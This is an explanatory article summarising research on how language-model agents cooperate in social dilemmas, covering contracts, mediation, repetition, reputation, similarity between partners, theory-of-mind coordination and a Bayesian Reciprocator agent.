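With the contract, cooperating is better whatever the other player does, which turns the dilemma into a harmony game. Any payment above 1 point has this effect.

Each model proposed its own mediator or contract, the models voted for the proposals they approved of, and the winning proposal was added to the game. A contract took effect only if every player accepted it.

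Tewolde and colleagues prove that all these mechanisms can support cooperation. If every player prefers some outcome of a game to one of its Nash equilibria, a mediator or a contract lets them reach that outcome's payoffs in equilibrium. Repetition or the fuller reputation record also does, if another round is likely enough. The proof uses a version of Grim for each mechanism, in which everyone follows the cooperative plan, but if somebody departs from it, everyone goes back to the original equilibrium.

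The theorem concerns subgame perfect equilibria, in which each player's plan must still be a best response after any earlier moves, so plans that rely on threats nobody would carry out don't qualify. For the shorter reputation record, Tewolde and colleagues prove only the weaker result for ordinary Nash equilibrium. Universal defection also remains an equilibrium under every mechanism, so the theorem shows only that cooperation among selfish players is possible.

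### Which changes worked

The next table shows the average payoffs, rescaled so that 0 is what players earn when all defect and 1 is what they earn when all cooperate. The values don't measure how often players cooperated.

| Mechanism | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods | Traveler's dilemma | Trust game | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.07 |
| Reputation, fuller record | 0.36 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.43 | 0.23 |
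| Reputation, shorter record | 0.41 | 0.17 | 0.04 | 0.67 | 0.32 |
| Repetition | 0.77 | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.89 | 0.59 |
| Mediation | 0.83 | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.70 |
| Contracts | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.80 |

The averages tend to be higher when a player has to predict less about the others. Under a well-designed contract, she doesn't need to predict anything. With a good mediator, she loses nothing by delegating, even if no one else does. Repetition requires her to predict how her partner will react, and reputation requires her to predict how strangers will read her record. This is one interpretation of six averages, and it doesn't fit the trust game, where repetition did best.

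Mediation did much worse than contracts in the public goods game. GPT-4o and Qwen often failed to delegate to the mediator, and in a group of three, a single player who doesn't delegate can make a cautious mediator withhold the other two players' contributions.

Reputation failed to support cooperation partly because most of the models often defected in the first round. In the public goods game and the traveler's dilemma, all but the two Gemini models free-rode or undercut 50% to 100% of the time in that round, so their next partners saw a poor record. The models also cooperated less with partners who had just cooperated than with partners who had no history.

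The fuller record should have been more useful, since it can show that a defection was justified, but it lowered the average from 0.32 to 0.23. In the prisoner's dilemma, reputation also tended to work better when another round was less likely, even though the incentive to cooperate is weaker then. So the models' cooperation here probably didn't come from working out the equilibrium.

The ranking almost reverses in a stag hunt, which Tewolde and colleagues ran for comparison. When both players hunted stag, each earned 5 points. The average payoff was 3.67 with no mechanism, 4.33 with contracts, 4.79 with repetition and 4.96 with the shorter reputation record. Hunting stag is worthwhile without any added payment if the other player does it too, so a player only needs a reason to expect that, and a record can provide one. Contracts did little for GPT-4o and Qwen, perhaps because the contracts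 complicated a simple problem.

### Why selection raised cooperation

Tewolde and colleagues also simulated a population whose users gradually switch to whichever model earns more. All six models started with equal shares. At each of 1,000 steps, the simulation increased the shares of the higher-earning models and reduced the others. The models did not learn during the simulation, so only their shares changed.

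With no mechanism, the average score fell from 0.07 to 0.02, because the most cooperative model, GPT-4o, earned the least and disappeared. With repetition, mediation or contracts, the average rose to between 0.99 and 1. (The researchers couldn't run this simulation for reputation, because its partners change within a game.)

A simpler population shows why selection can push in opposite directions. Suppose half the players follow Grim in the repeated prisoner's dilemma and half always defect. With an 80% chance of another round, these are their average payoffs per round:

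| Player | Against Grim | Against Always Defect | Average in this population |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grim | 2 | 0.8 | 1.4 |
| Always Defect | 1.4 | 1 | 1.2 |

Grim players earn more than defectors, so their share of the population grows. As it grows, they meet more partners who cooperate, which widens the gap in earnings. If each pair met only once, cooperators in the same population would earn 1 and defectors 2, so cooperation would die out.

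Selection doesn't always help cooperation, even when the game is repeated. In this example, Grim spreads only if it starts with more than a quarter of the population. Below that, its players meet too many defectors, and Always Defect takes over. The near-perfect scores in *CoopEval* therefore depend on most of the six models already being able to cooperate with one another. A population made up mostly of poor cooperators might have ended up at mutual defection.

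Selection also removed some models that had done well against weak partners. In the public goods game with contracts, Qwen initially averaged 1.78 points, more than the 1.5 that everyone earns when all cooperate. Claude averaged 0.85, less than the 1 point it would have earned if everyone had defected. Tewolde and colleagues describe Claude as sometimes too nice under contracts. After the mix of models changed, Qwen's payoff fell to 1.47 and it lost its lead.

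### The same model with and without reasoning

The two versions of Gemini 3 Flash give the most direct evidence on whether reasoning helps a model use these mechanisms. The scores use the same 0-to-1 scale, but a single model can score above 1 by collecting payments or exploiting its partners.

| Mechanism | With reasoning | Without reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.09 | 0.13 |
| Reputation, fuller record | 0.15 | 0.09 |
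| Reputation, shorter record | 0.28 | 0.20 |
| Repetition | 0.63 | 0.65 |
| Mediation | 0.87 | 0.85 |
| Contracts | 1.06 | 1.14 |

Reasoning made little difference. The two columns differ by at most 0.08, while adding a mediator raised the values in both by more than 0.7. The reasoning version's slight advantage with reputation is unreliable. Tewolde and colleagues reran reputation in the prisoner's dilemma with different record lengths and chances of another round. Including the original settings, the version without reasoning earned more in six of ten comparisons.

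The scores also depend on what the partners did, so similar payoffs could come from different choices. But the result is consistent with the idea that reasoning supports cooperation only where cooperating is already a best response. Reasoning can help a player find a profitable way to cooperate, but Gemini seems to have found one even without it. Tewolde and colleagues suggest that developers now train even their non-reasoning models on text written by reasoning models, which might explain how Gemini did this.

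The other models' written reasoning fits this account and suggests that they cooperated because doing so raised their own payoffs. A judge model, GPT-5.2, sorted their arguments into 15 types. Under the mechanisms, the most common were maximising one's own payoff and playing an equilibrium strategy. Arguments about fairness hardly ever appeared.

### A partner who thinks alike

Contracts and repetition change what a player earns. Kundu and colleagues instead kept the payoffs fixed, using those of the prisoner's dilemma in *CoopEval*. They told each model that the other agent's decision-making was similar to its own by some percentage, and varied only that percentage, from 0% to 100%.

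Their behavioural model treats the percentage as the chance, b, that the partner will make the same change of plan as the player. Suppose she starts from the plan to defect, which earns 1 point when both players follow it. If she switches to cooperating, the partner switches too with probability b, and otherwise he still defects. She can therefore expect

2b + 0(1 − b) = 2b

This exceeds 1 when b is above 50%. The threshold is the same starting from joint cooperation. A player who switches to defecting can expect b + 3(1 − b) = 3 − 2b, which is less than the 2 she already has when b is above 50%. So mutual defection is the only stable outcome when b is below 50%, and joint cooperation is the only stable outcome when b is above 50%.

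At b = 0, the partner's plan does not vary with the player's own, and the model gives the ordinary Nash equilibrium. At b = 1, the two players are effectively copies of each other, so each should choose the action that gives the highest payoff when both take it.

The threshold depends on the relative sizes of the payoffs. Kundu and colleagues raised the reward for joint cooperation to 5 and the temptation to defect to 6, which lowers the threshold from 50% to 20%. Raising them to 10 and 11 lowers it to 10%. As expected, Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemma 4 began to cooperate almost every time at between 10% and 30% likeness. Multiplying all the payoffs by 3 or 10 leaves the threshold at 50%, and doing so made no clear difference to the models' behavior.

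In the original game, six of the nine models always defected at 0% likeness, reached full cooperation between 60% and 80%, and always cooperated at 100%. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every level. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most at 80% likeness, in seven of ten samples, then less as likeness rose, and always defected at 100%.

Part of the delay beyond 50% may come from how a model imagines an unlike partner. The behavioural model assumes that he defects, and most of the written reasoning did too. In a few cases, a model assumed instead that he would do the opposite of whatever it did, which makes defecting look more attractive:

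| Likeness | Cooperating earns | Defecting earns, if an unlike partner defects | Defecting earns, if an unlike partner does the opposite |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.8 | 1 | 2.2 |
| 60% | 1.2 | 1 | 1.8 |
| 80% | 1.6 | 1 | 1.4 |

On the second assumption, the threshold is 75%. Two models could therefore do the arithmetic equally well and still disagree at 60%.

Kundu and colleagues varied reasoning effort for one model, Gemini 3 Flash, using four settings from no reasoning to high. The switch from defecting to cooperating stayed in roughly the same place. It was most gradual at low effort and very sharp at high effort, where Gemini defected below 50% and cooperated above it, as recommended under the behavioural model. More effort made Gemini more consistent rather than more or less cooperative overall. If the pattern holds for other models, extra reasoning would raise cooperation above the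 threshold and lower it below. With one model and ten samples per setting, though, the exact shape of the curve is uncertain.

### Is likeness a good reason to cooperate?

The argument for cooperating is that a player's own choice is evidence of what the other player will choose. If two agents run the same model on the same prompt and one cooperates, the other probably does too. Each can then expect about 2 points from cooperating and about 1 from defecting. Evidential decision theory implies that they should cooperate, because it ranks each action by how well an agent would expect to do if it learned that it had chosen that action.

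The objection is that defection is still dominant. Both players choose at the same time, so neither choice can affect the other. Causal decision theory evaluates an action only by what it causes, so it recommends defecting even against an exact copy.

Both arguments appear in the models' written reasoning, sometimes from the same model at the same level of likeness. At 80% likeness, Claude Haiku 4.5 once calculated 1.6 points for cooperating against 1.4 for defecting, and cooperated. In another run, it wrote that two rational players facing the same payoffs would both see that defection is dominant, and it defected. GPT-5.4 mini gave the same argument at 100%. By this argument, likeness is no reason to cooperate because it only makes mutual defection more certain.

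Both arguments are short and valid on their own assumptions, so they differ in those assumptions rather than in depth of reasoning. A model could think for much longer without settling which assumption to use. Kundu and colleagues cite an Anthropic evaluation in which more capable models leaned further towards evidential decision theory. If that trend continues, more capable models may cooperate more with partners they believe to be like them, but this would come from a change in their decision theory rather than an extra step in predicting the partner.

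A player who accepts the evidential argument still needs to know how likely her partner is to cooperate given that she does. A general similarity score may be of little help in estimating this. Two programs that always defect agree 100% of the time, but their record of agreement doesn't show what one would do if the other cooperated.

The models did not carefully distinguish relevant similarity scores from irrelevant ones. Some scores were presented as comparisons of two sequences of random coin tosses or die rolls, which have nothing to do with how an agent decides. Gemini and Claude still cooperated more when these scores were higher. DeepSeek and Gemma mostly recognised the scores as noise, but when the score was 100%, DeepSeek still cooperated about 25% of the time and Gemma about 67%. The wording of the prompt also affected cooperation. When it described how different the players were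 instead of how similar, Claude always defected, and Gemma cooperated only at a difference of 0%.

The behavioural model also fails to explain the results in groups. In Kundu and colleagues' three-player public goods game, a player loses half a point by contributing and gains half a point from each other player's contribution. If each of the other two follows her with probability b, she expects to gain b points from them, so the threshold is again 50%. But DeepSeek and Gemma never contributed more than 42% of the time, even at 100% likeness, and Claude never contributed. Kundu and colleagues point out that at 50% likeness, both partners join in only a quarter of the time. This shouldn't matter to a selfish player, because she gains from each contribution separately, but the models may have reasoned as if they needed both.

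### Staying one step apart

Being alike can also be a disadvantage. *Adaptive Theory of Mind for LLM-based Multi-Agent Coordination* (Mu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) studies a game in which two agents each choose A or B. Both earn 5 points if they choose differently and nothing if they match. As in snowdrift, each agent wants to do the opposite of the other, but their interests never conflict, so this isn't a mixed-motive game.

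The researchers built agents with different orders of theory of mind from the same model, Llama-3.3-70B. An order-0 agent doesn't predict its partner's choice, and each higher order responds to the choice it expects from a partner one order below. Each pair played 15 rounds, so the maximum was 75 points. These are the average scores when the agents could see only the previous round:

| | Partner of order 0 | Partner of order 1 | Partner of order 2 |
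|---|---|---|---|
| **Order 0** | 0 | 75 | 0 |
| **Order 1** | 75 | 0 | 75 |
| **Order 2** | 0 | 75 | 0 |

Every pair started just after a clash, in which both agents had made the same choice. An order-0 agent switches after a clash. An order-1 agent expects its partner to switch, so it stays put and the two coordinate at once. An order-2 agent expects its partner to stay put, so it switches, as an order-0 agent does. A pair clashes again if both agents switch or both stay.

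Mu and colleagues conclude that partners coordinate best when their reasoning orders differ by one. This seems to be because even-order agents act one way and odd-order agents act the other. If so, an order-0 agent should also coordinate with an order-3 agent, but the experiment only went up to order 2.

This is the clearest case so far of language-model agents reversing their action with each added step of reasoning, as theory predicts for snowdrift. However, the researchers imposed the steps, and the agents had no reason to compete. In snowdrift they would, because one player has to accept the smaller payoff, so each might try to be the one who stays in the car while the other shovels.

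The pattern also appeared in harder tasks. In two games where agents had to get past each other on a grid, pairs one order apart finished in 6 to 8 steps on average, while other pairs took 23 to 30, with 30 counting as a failure. In a cooking game with a limit of 100 steps, pairs one order apart averaged 44 to 51 steps and other pairs 84 to 100. The advantage was less consistent when the researchers added a third option to the choosing game and made the model's answers more random. Many badly matched pairs then coordinated by luck.

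A higher order therefore helps only with some partners. If an agent is equally likely to meet a partner of each of the three orders in the table, it averages 50 points at order 1 and 25 at order 0 or 2. *How much does it help to know what she knows you know?* (2013), by De Weerd, Verbrugge and Verheij, used simulated agents to study how much such reasoning helps, and was one of the works that inspired Mu and colleagues. Mu and colleagues went no higher than order 2, partly because earlier research, including a 2014 paper by Devaine, Hollard and Daunizeau, suggests that people usually stop there.

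Since no fixed order is best, Mu and colleagues built an agent that estimates its partner's order. It compares three imagined partners, of orders 0, 1 and 2, to see which best predicts the real one. One version always uses the imagined partner that has been most accurate so far. It scored 70 to 75 points with partners of a fixed order, but two copies of it scored 0 together because they revised their estimates in step and kept clashing. Another version picks an imagined partner at random, favouring the accurate ones, and two copies of it scored about 68. The randomness helped because it let the copies act differently, whereas thinking one step further would have moved both together.

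### Knowing whom to help

Estimating a partner's depth of reasoning is useful when both sides want to coordinate. In a social dilemma, a player also needs to know whether the partner will return a favour. *Evolving general cooperation with a Bayesian theory of mind* (Kleiman-Weiner, Vientós and colleagues, 2025) introduces the Bayesian Reciprocator, a simulated agent (not a language model) that infers this from the partner's behaviour.

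A Bayesian Reciprocator values its own payoff, plus each other player's payoff weighted by the probability it assigns to that player also being a Bayesian Reciprocator. If it can give up 1 point so that its partner gains 3, it does so when that probability is above one-third, because 3 times the probability then exceeds 1.

It begins with a belief of 50% and divides the rest among the other types. Say these are a selfish type that never gives and an altruistic type that always does, and players act by mistake about 2.5% of the time. Here is how two reciprocators, Alice and Bob, could recover from a mistake by Bob:

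1. Bob means to give but keeps his points by accident. Alice's belief that he is a reciprocator falls from 50% to below 5%.
2. Alice keeps her points in return. Bob knows what his own move looked like, so he realises that a reciprocator would have done the same. His belief in her rises to about 66%.
3. Bob gives. Alice's belief in him returns to about 50%, and she starts giving again.

Two tit-for-tat players could keep punishing each other after the same slip. Bob avoids this by considering what Alice believes about him (a second-order belief). Without this belief, he couldn't tell her justified refusal from selfishness.

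Tracking beliefs about beliefs about beliefs would soon become unmanageable, so Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues use a shortcut. The agent assumes that Alice's beliefs about Bob match those of an outsider who saw everything that both Alice and Bob saw. This single set of shared beliefs replaces the nested beliefs, so the agent doesn't need a fixed number of levels of reasoning.

The researchers then simulated evolution in small populations, where types that earned more tended to spread. The benefits and costs of giving varied between interactions. Selfish players did best when each pair interacted only once or twice, but reciprocators became the most common type when pairs interacted three or more times. With nine interactions per pair, reciprocators outcompeted selfish players as long as fewer than about 30% of actions were mistakes.

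Reciprocators could also succeed when nobody met the same partner twice, if enough interactions were public. Observers who misread an interaction did more harm than players who acted by mistake. When everyone could watch every interaction, selfish players took over once about 7.5% of observations were wrong.

In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, the Bayesian Reciprocator competed with tit-for-tat, Always Defect and several other well-known strategies. It was the most common strategy under nearly all the conditions tested. It also sustained cooperation in games that were too short, or had too many mistakes, for the other strategies to sustain cooperation without it.

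The agent's success depends on valuing the payoffs of others like itself as well as on reasoning. Valuing those payoffs makes giving its best choice even in an interaction that brings no later reward. Unconditional altruists value others' payoffs too, but they can't stop selfish players from exploiting them. The selfish players in these simulations don't plan ahead and take the most points available each time. A selfish player who could infer its partners' types equally well might give while it expected favours in return and stop near the end. Adding such a player to the simulation would show how much of the cooperation depends on caring about the partner.
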